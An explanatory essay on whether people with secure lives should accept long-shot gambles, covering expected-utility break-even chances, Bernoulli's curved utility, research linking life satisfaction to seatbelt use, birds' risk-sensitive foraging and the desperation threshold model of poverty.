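# Whether a person with a secure life should accept a long-shot gamble that could wreck it

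## The three outcomes and the chance at which a gamble becomes worth taking

Decision theory is the study of how a person should choose when the outcome is uncertain. Its textbook examples are bets and lotteries, but the same reasoning applies to larger decisions in which a person could lose something worth keeping. For example, a patient whose illness is under control may consider a dangerous cure, or an employee with a steady salary may consider quitting to found a company.

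The choice has three possible outcomes. A person who declines the gamble keeps their present life (S). A person who accepts gets either the win (W), which is better than their present life, or the wreck (R), which is worse. The gamble is a long shot if the win is unlikely. The standard theory gives a way to calculate how likely the win must be before accepting makes sense, and the answer can differ enormously between two people who face the same offer. The theory does not imply that long shots as a class should be accepted or declined.

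Marta has good health, work she enjoys and savings. Colin has lost his job, owes money and sees few people. Someone offers each of them the same gamble, in which a win would bring a splendid life and a wreck would bring destitution and illness. Here Colin has the better reason to accept, because he has less to lose. That reasoning does not hold for every gamble, and we need numbers for how good the outcomes are to see when it does.

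### Putting numbers on outcomes

A utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the person choosing. The choice can depend on how far apart the outcomes are in utility, as well as on their order. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If staying dry with the umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet 0, and staying dry without the umbrella 10, then taking it is worth 5 and leaving it at home is worth 4 on average. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order is the same, but leaving it at home is now better, because it is worth 4.4 on average and taking it is worth 4.

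John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose theory of utility appeared in 1944, measured those distances with lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The traveller compares a sure trip to Bangkok with a ticket that leads to Cardiff with some probability and to Amsterdam otherwise, and the probability is adjusted until the two are equally attractive. If that happens at a three-in-four chance of Cardiff, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, so Bangkok gets 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5.

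The value of a gamble is then its expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities, each weighted by its probability. If the letters W and R now stand for the utilities of the win and the wreck, and p for the chance of winning, the gamble is worth

pW + (1 − p)R.

The lottery method compares one person's outcomes with each other, but it gives no common scale for two people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two travellers could make identical choices among the three cities even if one loves Cardiff and the other finds it only the least bad option. Putting Marta and Colin on one scale therefore takes an extra assumption, and a reader who dislikes it can treat them as one person at two points in the same life.

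### The break-even chance

Accepting is exactly as good as declining when the gamble's expected utility equals the utility of the present life:

pW + (1 − p)R = S.

Subtract R from both sides to get p(W − R) = S − R, and divide. The break-even probability is

p* = (S − R)/(W − R).

The numerator is the distance from the secure life to the wreck, and the denominator is the distance from the wreck to the win. A person who follows expected utility accepts the gamble if the chance of winning is above p* and declines if it is below. Adding a constant to all three numbers, or multiplying them all by a constant, doesn't change p* because the constant cancels out.

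Suppose the wreck has a utility of 10 and the win a utility of 100, a range of 90 points. Marta's baseline welfare (how well her life is going before the offer) is 85, and Colin's is 15. Marta would fall 75 points if she lost, so she needs a 75/90, or 83%, chance of winning to break even. Colin would fall only 5 points, so he needs a 5/90, or 5.6%, chance. At an even chance, the gamble has an expected utility of 55 for either of them, which is 30 below Marta's baseline and 40 above Colin's.

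In a real long shot, with a 1% chance of winning, the gamble is worth 10.9, and Colin should refuse it too. A 1% chance breaks even only if W − R is 100 times the possible fall, S − R. Colin's possible fall is 5, so he would need a win with a utility of 510. Marta's is 75, so she would need W − R = 7,500, which makes W = 7,510 on a scale where a splendid life scores 100. Such a prize can exist only if utility has no ceiling below 7,510.

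How bad the wreck would be matters as much as how good the current life is. Colin's break-even chance is only 5.6% because the wreck is hardly worse than what he has. If the wreck were instead at −100, say years of severe pain, his break-even chance would jump to 115/200, or 57.5%, while Marta's would rise only to 92.5%. People who say they have nothing to lose are making a claim about the wreck (R) as well as their current life (S), and they can be wrong about either.

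### Curved utility and the size of a fortune

So far the utilities have been stipulated. For money, a long tradition starting with the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli derives them from a person's wealth. In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954), the English translation of a Latin paper from 1738, Bernoulli imagined a very poor man with a lottery ticket that pays 20,000 ducats or nothing with equal probability. The ticket is worth 10,000 on average, but Bernoulli thought the poor man would do well to avoid the risk by selling it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price.

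The explanation is that a ducat means more to the poor man. Economists call utility concave when each further gain adds less than the one before, which favours caution, and convex when each adds more, which favours gambling. If someone stakes all of their $50 on a bet that ends with either $100 or nothing, and utility rises in step with money, the bet breaks even at a 50% chance of winning. If utility is the square root of money (concave), it breaks even at 71%, and if utility is the square of money (convex), at 25%. One person's utility can have both shapes. Stefánsson recounts in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that the economists Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage tried in 1948 to explain why people visit casinos and also insure their houses, and proposed a curve that is convex for small sums and concave for larger ones.

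Bernoulli assumed that the utility of a small gain is proportional to the gain and inversely proportional to the person's existing wealth. Adding up these small gains produces a concave curve on which utility grows with the logarithm of wealth, so each doubling of a fortune adds the same amount of utility. On this curve, an owner of the lottery ticket should sell it for 9,000 ducats if their other wealth is less than 40,500, and a person should buy it at that price only if they have more than 49,500.

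The logarithm is a good test of the idea that people with less should gamble more. Consider a bet that either multiplies a person's wealth by ten or divides it by ten. Someone with $1,000 ends up with $10,000 or $100; someone with $1 million ends up with $10 million or $100,000. In base-ten logarithms the win adds 1 to the utility of each and the wreck takes away 1, so p* = 1/2 for both. Their baselines differ a thousandfold and it makes no difference, because the whole gamble has moved down the scale with the poorer person. (In dollars the bet is hugely favourable at those odds. It leaves each of them, on average, with about five times what they started with.)

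If the stake is a fixed sum of money, a poorer person has more reason to be cautious. Bernoulli had two players with 100 ducats each put up 50 on an even chance, and calculated that the bet was as bad for each of them as a sure loss of more than 13 ducats. For a player with 200 ducats, the equivalent loss was only a little over 6. The poorer player would need about a 63% chance of winning to break even, and the richer one about 56%. Bernoulli applied the same reasoning to insurance. A Petersburg merchant expects a cargo worth 10,000 rubles, five ships in a hundred sink on the route, and cover costs 800 rubles. The merchant should go without insurance only if he owns more than about 5,043 rubles besides the cargo. Wealth makes a loss of a given size easier to bear, but it helps much less when the wealth itself is at stake.

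The shape of the curve also affects how much people should pay to improve their odds. According to *Paying to Improve Your Chances* (McGuire, Pratt and Zeckhauser, 1991), a more risk-averse person pays less to raise a small chance of a good outcome and more to reduce a small chance of a bad one. A switching probability, which depends on the people and the outcomes, separates the two cases. For example, a model who buys an expensive portfolio of photographs is usually gambling, while a homeowner who installs a lightning rod is insuring against a loss.

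But curvature probably does not explain all of people's caution. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that if an expected-utility maximiser turns down an even chance of winning $105 or losing $100 at every level of wealth, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning any sum, however large. Stefánsson treats this as a serious challenge to the theory as a description of behaviour. Buchak (2016) raises a conceptual worry in *Why high-risk, non-expected-utility-maximizing gambles can be rational and beneficial*. She contrasts a person who prefers a sure $50 to a coin flip for $100 because a bus ticket home costs exactly $50 with a person who values every dollar equally and simply dislikes risk. Her alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, lets a rational person give the best or the worst results more weight than their probability.

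### When a low baseline does favour gambling

Colin's break-even chance was much lower than Marta's because the gamble had the same floor and ceiling for both. The wreck left either of them at 10 and the win took either of them to 100, wherever they had started. Removing the floor and the ceiling separately shows how much each contributes to the difference.

| Terms of the gamble | Marta (S = 85) | Colin (S = 15) |
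|---|---|---|
| Win leads to 100, wreck leads to 10 | 83% | 5.6% |
| Win leads to 100, wreck costs 5 points | 25% | 5.6% |
| Win adds 15 points, wreck leads to 10 | 83% | 25% |
| Win adds 15 points, wreck costs 5 points | 25% | 25% |

The difference between them disappears in the bottom row. A floor helps people who are already near it because they have little left to lose, and a ceiling hurts people near the top because they have little left to gain.

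A prize of fixed size works rather like a ceiling, because it limits how far a rich person can multiply their wealth. Suppose utility is again logarithmic and the wreck again takes nine tenths of a person's wealth, but the win is $1 million for everyone. For someone with $1,000, that prize multiplies wealth about a thousandfold, and the bet breaks even at a 25% chance of winning. For someone with $1 million, it only doubles wealth, and the break-even chance is 77%. The poorer person can accept worse odds because they stake less money for the same prize. If the stake were also a fixed sum, losing it would hurt the poorer person more, which would work against the effect of the fixed prize.

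A threshold, meaning a level of resources at which a small change makes a large difference, can reverse the usual pattern. Bernoulli gave the example, which he set aside as a rare exception, of a rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom. The extra 2,000 may be worth more to him than to a poorer man who is free. Colin assigns a utility of 15 to prison with money, 10 to prison without money, and 100 to freedom. With those numbers, the prisoner should stake his whole purse on any chance of freedom better than 5.6%. A person just above a threshold has the opposite problem, because even a modest loss could take them below it.

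### Is some chance of winning always high enough?

All of this assumes that averaging is the right way to value a gamble. That is easy to justify for someone who makes the same bet thousands of times, since their average result will almost certainly be close to the expected utility. But Marta has only one life to stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people choose a career or a spouse a handful of times at most, and long-run arguments give little reason to use averages for such choices.

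Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person whose preferences meet certain conditions, or axioms, will choose as if maximising expected utility, even in a choice made only once. The person must be able to compare any two options, and must not prefer A to B, B to C and then C to A. If two gambles share a possible result with the same probability, that result must not affect the choice between them. The last condition, continuity, bears most directly on wrecks. It requires that whenever W is better than S and S is better than R, some probability strictly between 0 and 1 makes a gamble between W and R exactly as good as S. So however terrible the wreck, some chance of winning short of certainty is high enough to justify risking it.

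Continuity is a weaker requirement than it may sound, since Marta can accept it and still turn down nearly every long shot. It looks harder to accept when the win is trivial. Many people say they wouldn't risk death for ten dollars at any odds. Stefánsson and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy both give the usual reply, which is that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill they had dropped, though a car might kill them on the way. In Marta's numbers, a win that improved her life from 85 to 85.01 would justify at most a one-in-7,501 risk of the wreck.

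The reply shows that people do take such risks, but not that someone who refused would be irrational. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz press this point in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*. They also consider the argument that a person who always refuses tiny risks will forgo many small gains, which add up. They answer that a policy can be unreasonable even if a single decision that fits it is not. That answer seems more convincing for a once-in-a-lifetime gamble than for crossing the street, which people do every day.

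A series of small steps raises a harder problem for the objector. The philosopher Larry Temkin imagined a row of incomes that starts above $1 million a year and falls to zero, one dollar at a time. Anywhere in the row, it seems fine to risk one dollar for a good enough chance of gaining another, but it seems wrong to risk the entire income for one extra dollar, whatever the odds. Temkin argued that these two judgements cannot both hold if some standard principles are true. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz found his proof faulty because it assumed expected utility theory from the start, and they supplied a better one.

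Their proof is short when there are five outcomes, a to e, from best to worst. If small risks are acceptable, b is exactly as good as some gamble between a and c. Likewise, c is as good as a gamble between b and d, and d is as good as a gamble between c and e. If we replace d with its equivalent gamble, and then c with its own, we find that b is as good as a compound gamble that yields a at best and carries some chance of e. If every gamble has even odds, that chance is one in eight. With a million steps it would be unimaginably small but not zero, and the objector held that no chance of ruin is small enough to accept.

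We must reject at least one of the argument's assumptions. One could deny that swapping equally good prizes leaves a gamble's value unchanged, a principle that Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call notoriously controversial. They think it may be better to doubt the small steps themselves, which resemble the old puzzle of the heap: taking away one grain never seems to matter, yet eventually the heap is gone. Or one could hold that, somewhere between a satisfactory life and a disastrous one, outcomes become so bad that no benefit can make up for a greater risk of them, for instance by giving survival absolute priority. This blocks the argument, but it also means that even the slightest increase in the risk of death outweighs any other benefit, so Marta could not justify crossing the road even for ten million dollars.

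## Seatbelts: do people who enjoy their lives take fewer risks with them?

Someone who drives without a seatbelt accepts a risk of dying in a crash to avoid a little bother. Marta should refuse this gamble at odds that Colin could accept, because she would lose more by dying. *Happiness as a driver of risk-avoiding behavior* (Goudie, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2012) uses the same reasoning to predict that the more people enjoy life, the more trouble they will take to stay alive, and tests this on survey answers from more than 300,000 Americans.

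The researchers chose seatbelts because driving is one of the few common activities in a rich country that can kill a person at once, and because wearing a belt takes almost no effort. Seatbelt use also has an advantage over smoking as a measure because it is less likely to depend on old attitudes, whereas a smoker's habit may go back to a decision made decades ago.

### How much care a person should take

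In the model, a person chooses how much care to take, a. More care raises the chance of living, p(a). Being alive has a utility of u and death has a utility of v, and both are fixed. Care also has a cost in time and bother, c(a), which rises faster and faster as the person takes more of it. Expected utility is then

EU = p(a)u + (1 − p(a))v − c(a).

A little extra care raises the chance of living at the rate p′(a). Each bit of that chance is worth u − v, since it replaces death with life. The extra care also raises the cost, at the rate c′(a). The best level of care is the one at which the two balance:

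p′(a)(u − v) = c′(a).

Now suppose life gets better, so that u rises. The left side grows and the right side stays the same. A little more care is now worth more than it costs, and the person adds care until the rising cost catches up. If a* is the best level, differentiating the condition gives

da*/du = p′(a*) / [c″(a*) − p″(a*)(u − v)].

The numerator is positive because care makes survival more likely. The denominator is also positive, because otherwise a* would not be the best choice. So the chosen level of care always rises with u.

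How fast care rises depends on the functions. If each unit of care adds the same amount to the chance of living, and the bother grows with the square of care, the chosen level is proportional to u − v. With death at a utility of 0, Marta at 85 would take almost six times as much care as Colin at 15. But wearing a seatbelt is a yes-or-no choice. Suppose the bother of wearing one is worth a thousandth of a point. Marta should buckle up if the belt cuts her chance of dying by more than 1 in 85,000, and Colin if it cuts his by more than 1 in 15,000. They would behave differently only if the actual reduction lay between those two figures.

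The prediction depends on precautions taking the same effort for everyone. If buckling up feels harder to a depressed person, unhappy people will do it less often even if they value their lives as highly as anyone else. Surveys also don't measure u directly. A driver who dies loses the rest of their life, but an interviewer learns only how satisfied they are today. Goudie and colleagues' phrase "rational carelessness" is fair only if today's satisfaction is a good guide to the years ahead, and a miserable 25-year-old may have decades of better life to lose.

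### What Americans told the interviewers

The seatbelt data come from a telephone survey that the US government ran in 2008. The 313,354 respondents rated their life satisfaction on a four-level scale and their seatbelt use on a five-level scale from "always" to "never". Among the very satisfied, 86.7% always wore a seatbelt and 1.2% never did, compared with 77.2% and 4.7% among the very dissatisfied.

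Goudie and colleagues then adjusted for sex, age, race, marital status, education, employment, income, state and month of interview. After this adjustment, the odds of always wearing a belt (the chance of doing so divided by the chance of not doing so) were 1.383 times as high for each step up the satisfaction scale. If one person has an 80% chance of always wearing a belt, a similar person one step higher has a chance of about 85%. The paper in one place describes 1.383 as the advantage of the very satisfied, but the regression codes satisfaction from 1 to 4, so the figure applies to a single step. Women's odds were about twice men's, a larger difference than that for one step in satisfaction.

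About 95% of the sample said they were satisfied or very satisfied with their lives, and only 3,295 people said they were very dissatisfied, so few felt they had little to lose. Since 83% of all respondents always wore a seatbelt, the figure for everyone who was less than very satisfied must be about 80%. That is about seven points lower than the figure for the very satisfied, even though most of this group was satisfied. The figure for the very dissatisfied is only about three points lower still. The model allows for this, because the steps on the satisfaction scale need not represent equal differences in utility. But some of the pattern could also come from people who tend to choose the strongest answer available, which was "very satisfied" to one question and "always" to the other.

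Goudie and colleagues raise the related worry that people who care about making a good impression may exaggerate both their happiness and their seatbelt use. They reply that self-reports and roadside observations have converged over time, and in 2008 observers also found 83% of people belted. This suggests that self-reports are accurate on average, but it doesn't show that satisfied and dissatisfied people report equally honestly.

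The size of the effect depends on which other factors are adjusted for. In the first of a series of wider regressions, which already adjusted for smoking and heavy drinking, each step up in satisfaction was associated with an increase of 0.084 of a level on the five-level seatbelt scale. This fell to 0.039 as later regressions added general health, emotional support, binge drinking, medical check-ups and county of residence, among other things. The smaller figure is about the same as the difference between binge drinkers and others, and less than half the difference between daily smokers and people who never smoked. It is hard to know which figure to prefer. Binge drinking and missed check-ups may reflect caring less about one's life, in which case adjusting for them removes part of the effect under study. But the adjustment is needed if they are signs of an impulsive temperament, which is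 also possible.

A different method, which searched combinations of up to nine factors, identified state, sex and life satisfaction as the best predictors of seatbelt use. State matters partly because seatbelt laws differ. With this method, people who were very satisfied with their lives were 6.7 percentage points more likely than others to always wear a seatbelt, or 5.3 points after adjusting for factors linked to both satisfaction and seatbelt use.

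In the same regressions, belt use rises with age until people are past 70, although older people have fewer years left to protect. The value of their remaining life doesn't seem to explain this pattern, which fits poorly with the idea that people weigh what they have to lose. Older people may have other reasons to buckle up, such as more fragile bodies.

### Does dissatisfaction make people careless?

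Researchers can't assign people to be happy or unhappy, so Goudie and colleagues looked for an event that makes people unhappy but shouldn't otherwise affect their seatbelt use. They chose the early loss of a husband or wife, and their sample included 5,514 people widowed at 60 or younger.

Economists call such an event an instrumental variable. Other things equal, people widowed early scored about 0.17 of a level lower on the satisfaction scale and about 0.03 of a level lower on the belt scale. If the difference in satisfaction explains the whole difference in belt use, dividing the second number by the first gives the effect of a one-level rise in satisfaction, which is 0.188 of a level on the belt scale. This is more than twice the 0.081 from an ordinary regression, but the margin of error runs from about 0.06 to 0.32, so the two estimates are compatible.

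The assumption that bereavement affects belt use only through unhappiness is doubtful, and Goudie and colleagues say they can't test it. A spouse may have been the one who gave reminders to wear a belt. People who ignore belts may also marry others who do the same, which makes them more likely to lose a spouse in a crash. Widowhood also reduces expected income. The study's figures give some support to these other routes. At the same level of satisfaction, widowed people of all ages scored about 0.02 lower on the belt scale than married people. That is worryingly close to the 0.03 on which the test relies, although one can't subtract one from the other because the comparison groups differ.

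A second survey followed 13,027 young Americans over several years. In 2001 they rated their satisfaction with life, and in 2008, when they were around 30, they said whether they had been in a motor accident in the previous 12 months. Among those who had been very dissatisfied, 14.7% had been in an accident, compared with 9.5% of the very satisfied. The very dissatisfied group had only 11 accidents among 75 people, and four fewer would have erased the difference. But the rates for the levels in between were 13.1%, 11.4% and 10.2%, and a steady decline across thousands of people is harder to dismiss. After adjustment, each step up the five-level scale went with 10% lower odds of an accident, or 8% when Goudie and colleagues also took account of happiness in 2008.

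The 2008 accidents came after the dissatisfaction in 2001, so they did not cause it, but a lasting trait could have caused both. The regression does not account for how much people drove, and it includes crashes that were someone else's fault. Tiredness or distraction can cause an accident as easily as a low opinion of one's future can.

Conscientiousness is the most obvious candidate for such a trait. In *Are Risk Takers Happy?*, Zhang, Reeves and colleagues (2026) combined earlier results on personality and found that conscientious people tend to be more satisfied with life (a correlation of 0.27) and less inclined to take risks (−0.12). Goudie and colleagues did not include conscientiousness in their regressions, and they accept that future research will have to separate its influence from that of well-being.

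Impulsiveness is another possible explanation. In a 1996 study that Goudie and colleagues describe, Leith and Baumeister found that bad moods led people to take destructive risks only when they were also agitated. Sadness alone had no such effect, though it should have if people took risks because they had little to lose.

Unhappy people may also have less patience with small annoyances. In *Unhappiness Intensifies the Avoidance of Frequent Losses While Happiness Overcomes It*, Yechiam, Telpaz and colleagues (2016) had students choose repeatedly from four decks of cards whose payoffs they had to learn by experience. Every card in two of the decks paid 50 tokens, but in one, half the cards also took away 50, and in the other, one in ten took away 250. Both decks were worth 25 tokens a card on average. The other two lost tokens on average, one through frequent losses and the other through rarer,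 larger ones.

Before playing a card game, half of the 118 students listened to a recorded call from a rude and angry customer, and the others heard a neutral version. The annoyed students took 33.8% of their cards from the decks with frequent losses, compared with 42.5% for the others. In a second experiment with 130 students and no recording, those who rated themselves less happy also avoided frequent losses (correlation 0.31). The happiest 28% did not avoid them when the deck was profitable.

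Deciding whether to wear a seatbelt involves the same choice, between a small nuisance on every trip and a rare but much larger loss. People who find frequent small losses hard to bear would skip the belt without considering what their lives are worth. The stakes in the experiment were also tiny. One hundred tokens converted to one Israeli shekel, so even the worst card cost only 12.5 shekels. The unhappy students behaved much as unhappy drivers do, even though the gamble didn't threaten the lives they had.

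### Satisfied people who call themselves risk-takers

In Germany, people who are more satisfied with their lives say they are more willing to take risks in general, the opposite of what we would expect if having more to lose made people cautious in general. *Individual risk attitudes* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2009) found this in a 2004 survey of 22,019 adults, holding income, wealth, health, occupation and much else equal. Respondents rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, first in general and then in five areas of life, and their answers about the specific areas are more informative.

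| Kind of risk | Change in willingness for each extra point of life satisfaction |
|---|---|
| In general | +0.102 |
| Sports and leisure | +0.041 |
| Financial matters | +0.022 |
| Car driving | +0.011 |
| Career | +0.010 |
| Health | −0.012 |

Only the first two figures are clearly different from zero. Satisfied people see themselves as more willing to take risks than others, but the difference mostly disappears when the question is about something that could ruin or kill them.

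Dohmen and colleagues checked answers to the general question against behaviour. They offered 450 other Germans a choice between a sure sum and an even chance of 300 euros or nothing, and raised the sure sum step by step. People who had called themselves willing to take risks held out for a larger sum before they gave up the lottery, so the answers reflect real differences in behaviour. But the worst result of that lottery was winning nothing, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the same people would treat a gamble that could wreck their lives.

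In the German data, widowed people called themselves less willing to take risks, both in general and with their health, than single people with the same life satisfaction. Bereavement thus seems to affect attitudes to risk in some way other than through satisfaction, contrary to what the widowhood test assumes. That separate effect would make widowed people more careful, so the test would understate the effect of unhappiness on risk-taking.

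Later research agrees with the German finding that people who take more risks in general tend to be more satisfied with their lives. Overdick and De Neve (2026), in *Subjective wellbeing and behavioural preferences*, used data collected in 2012 from about 80,000 people in 76 countries. De Neve also co-wrote the seatbelt paper. Their measure of risk-taking combines a self-rating with choices in an experiment. People who scored one standard deviation higher on it were, on average, 0.225 points more satisfied with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10, and the results were similar across world regions. Pierno (2024), in *Does Life Satisfaction predict Economic Preferences?*, also found that satisfaction helps to predict attitudes to risk, but used the same survey data, so the two papers are not independent confirmation.

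These correlations cannot show which comes first. Bold people may end up with better lives, which is the direction Overdick and De Neve mostly discuss. People may also feel freer to take risks when they have money to fall back on, although the German comparison controls for income and wealth.

The link between willingness to take risks and well-being is also weak. Zhang and colleagues combined 61 results covering 36,659 people and found a correlation of 0.046 for well-being of all kinds. For life satisfaction alone it was 0.027, too small to distinguish from zero. They attribute the link to personality, since outgoing and emotionally stable people tend to be both happier and more willing to take risks. With the main personality traits held equal, the link with life satisfaction turned slightly negative (−0.028). Goudie and colleagues would predict a negative link, but one this small gives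 their theory little support.

### Small bets and large ones

Experiments by the psychologist Alice Isen seem to reconcile the two sets of results. As Goudie and colleagues recount, she put students in a good mood with a McDonald's gift certificate and then offered them bets. They were more willing than other students to make low-risk bets and less willing to make high-risk ones. If satisfaction with life works the same way, satisfied people could truthfully call themselves risk-takers and still wear their seatbelts.

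The break-even formula explains why happy people avoid large bets, but not why they are keener on small ones. If the stake and the prize are a fixed number of points, Marta and Colin need the same odds, but if a bet could leave either of them dead or destitute, she needs better ones. Satisfaction should therefore discourage large bets and make no difference to small ones. Happy people's keenness on small bets must have another cause, such as an outgoing personality or a greater tolerance for minor losses. The happiest students in Yechiam and colleagues' study had that tolerance.

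It is less clear that the formula explains Isen's large bets. A hamburger voucher hardly changes how good a student's life is or how much they have to lose. It does put them in a good mood, which a bad loss would spoil. People may protect a good mood and a good life in similar ways, but an experiment on one is weak evidence about the other. Moods may not matter much anyway. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis by Marini, which found that making people happy in the laboratory has a fairly small effect on the risks they take.

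The answers about driving are the main obstacle to a reconciliation. A crash is as dangerous for Germans as for Americans, so satisfied Germans should be less willing than others to take risks at the wheel, but they were neither more nor less willing. With over 13,000 answers, the margin of error allows a drop in willingness of at most about 0.02 points for each point of satisfaction, on a scale of 0 to 10. Perhaps people think of speeding when asked about driving risks, and speeding offers a thrill that driving without a belt does not. Or perhaps satisfied Americans wear belts for reasons unrelated to how much they have to lose, such as conscientiousness or patience with small nuisances.

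A study could distinguish these explanations by offering the same people both trivial and life-threatening risks and measuring their personalities. Neither 2026 paper does this. Overdick and De Neve use a single measure of risk-taking, and Zhang and colleagues leave the comparison of different kinds of risk to future research. For now, the seatbelt data suggest a modest link between enjoying life and protecting it, but the cause is still unknown.

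## Birds in winter and households near the cost of basic needs

Seatbelt surveys don't record how close each driver is to ruin, so they can't show whether people become careful at the right point. This is easier to study in small birds in winter. A bird can't feed in the dark and dies if its reserves run out before morning, so an experimenter can measure in seeds how close it is to starving. Bateson (2002) describes rufous hummingbirds, which weigh 3.5 grams and reach the Canadian Rockies in May, when the nights may still be freezing. They feed every 10 to 15 minutes from dawn to dusk, and at night they have to go torpid, slowing their metabolism until they can feed again.

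### The energy-budget rule

In 1981 the biologist David Stephens worked out how such a bird should choose between two feeding places that yield the same amount of food on average, one steadily and the other unpredictably. He assumed that the bird's reserves at dusk follow a bell curve with a certain mean and spread (standard deviation), and that the bird survives if they exceed a fixed need. The chance that it dies is then

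Φ((need − mean)/spread),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z spreads above its middle.

The mean is the same at both places, so the bird can choose only the spread. A larger spread brings the fraction closer to zero and the chance of death closer to 50%. This raises the chance of death if the mean is above the need, where the fraction is negative, and lowers it if the mean is below the need, where the fraction is positive. With a need of 100 units, the chances of dying are as follows.

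| Mean reserves at dusk | Steady food (spread of 5) | Variable food (spread of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 105 | 16% | 40% |
| 95 | 84% | 60% |

So the bird should choose the steady food if it expects to end the day with more than it needs and the variable food if it expects to have less. Biologists call this the energy-budget rule. Ten units of food are enough to reverse the choice. Gambling raises the hungry bird's chance of survival from 16% to 40%.

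Whether that bird is a risk-taker depends on what we mean by risk. Autzen (2023), in *The two faces of risk*, separates risk as variation in results from risk as the chance of harm. The hungry bird seeks variation in how much food it gets, which makes it less likely to die. Unlike Marta and Colin, it has no safe option, because it will probably die if it chooses the steady food.

The rule switches abruptly at the need, but the harm from breaking it changes gradually. Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, measure that harm by how much the choice changes the chance of survival. With a mean of 160 in the example above, a bird that chooses the variable food has about a 1 in 740 chance of dying each night, and one that chooses the steady food has practically none. With a mean of 40, the bird is almost certain to die whatever it chooses. Natural selection therefore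 puts little pressure on animals far from the threshold to choose correctly, and Lim and colleagues argue that indifference among well-fed animals is poor evidence against the rule. Their argument is reasonable, but it means that an experiment tests the rule properly only if the animals are close to the threshold.

### What juncos chose

Caraco (1981), in *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*, ran 84 tests on four juncos, small North American sparrows that needed 765 millet seeds a day under his conditions. He controlled how much food a bird could expect by withholding food for part of the day and then feeding it at a set rate. In the hungriest condition, a bird went four hours without food and could then expect 270 more seeds that day, but needed 602. In the most comfortable condition, it could expect 900.

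In each test, a bird chose between two dishes 25 times. One dish always held the same number of seeds, say three. The other was equally likely to hold fewer or more, say one or five. Caraco recorded a preference if the bird picked one dish at least 18 times.

| Food supply | Preferred steady dish | Preferred variable dish | No clear preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than enough (34 tests) | 26 | 2 | 6 |
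| Just enough (30 tests) | 11 | 3 | 16 |
| Too little (20 tests) | 0 | 19 | 1 |

The pattern is striking, but it comes from only three birds in each condition. *Risky Theories* (Kacelnik and Bateson, 1996) also points out that Caraco kept each bird's hourly intake fixed by making it wait longer after a larger reward. A lucky draw therefore brought no extra food over the day, and gambling could not have saved a hungry bird. If the rule explains what the juncos did, they must have been following a habit that helps them in the wild.

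Animals of many species prefer a variable wait to a fixed one, but that preference can't explain the switch, because the well-fed juncos faced the same kind of waits and chose the steady dish. Caraco and colleagues later avoided the question of waits by changing the temperature instead of the feeding rate. Given a choice between four seeds and an even chance of one or seven, yellow-eyed juncos preferred the variable dish at 1°C and the steady one at 19°C.

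Results for other species are much less consistent. Kacelnik and Bateson reviewed 59 studies covering 28 species, and 19 of these both changed the animals' energy supply and varied the amount of food on offer. Hunger pushed animals towards the variable option in 14 of the 19, but only eight showed a full reversal from caution to gambling. Kacelnik and Bateson suspected that the true failure rate was higher, since experiments that show no effect are hard to publish. Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, cite a 2013 review that gave the rule even less support, with only 10 of 35 studies finding the predicted switch.

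Some of the failures may not count for much because, as Lim and colleagues note, they tend to involve larger species, which can survive a bad day. Pigeons, for example, can live for long periods at three quarters of their normal weight. Other evidence is harder to dismiss. Houston and Rosenström point out that monkeys and people often abandon a variable option after a bad result. Under the rule, a hungry animal should never do that, because the bad result leaves it further short of what it needs. Rhesus macaques also gamble readily in laboratory tests but play safe when they forage in a large enclosure.

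The rule depends on whether the animal can expect to meet its need by dusk, so low reserves alone are not a reason to gamble. A thin bird with plenty of food ahead of it should play safe, and so perhaps should a poor person with a reliable income. A reviewer of Caraco's paper added that an animal in a permanently poor place might do better to reduce what it needs than to keep gambling.

### The cliff and the rock bottom

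Poverty seems to make people avoid some risks and take others. In a sample of 17,000 Swedes, people with less money were less likely to buy risky assets such as shares, even compared with others who invested the same total. Yet in the United States, people on low incomes spend more on lottery tickets. *Explaining the paradoxical effects of poverty on risk taking* (De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle, 2026) explains both patterns with the desperation threshold model, which resembles the winter bird's problem.

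The model starts from the fact that partly meeting many basic needs achieves little. A landlord can evict a tenant who pays 90% of the rent, so paying most of it does little to secure the home without the last tenth. If a household's resources fall below the level required to meet such needs, its utility drops steeply. Below that drop is rock bottom, where losing more money makes little difference because the household can't meet its needs anyway. A graph of utility against resources is therefore S-shaped, with a convex part below the threshold and a concave part above it. Basic needs include social ones. *The desperation threshold* (Du Buisson de Courson, 2026), a thesis that sets out the model at length, quotes Adam Smith's remark that a day labourer would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt.

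In one version, the utility of resources x is

U(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), plus x/50 if x is above zero,

where zero is the threshold. The fraction produces the cliff, and x/50 gives money a modest value beyond it. If x counts hundreds of euros, we can calculate what sure sum would be worth as much to a household as a 50% chance of €800, which is worth €400 on average.

| Household's position | Equally good sure sum |
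|---|---|
| €700 short of basic needs | €650 |
| €400 short | €415 |
| €50 above | €135 |
| €2,000 above | €400 |

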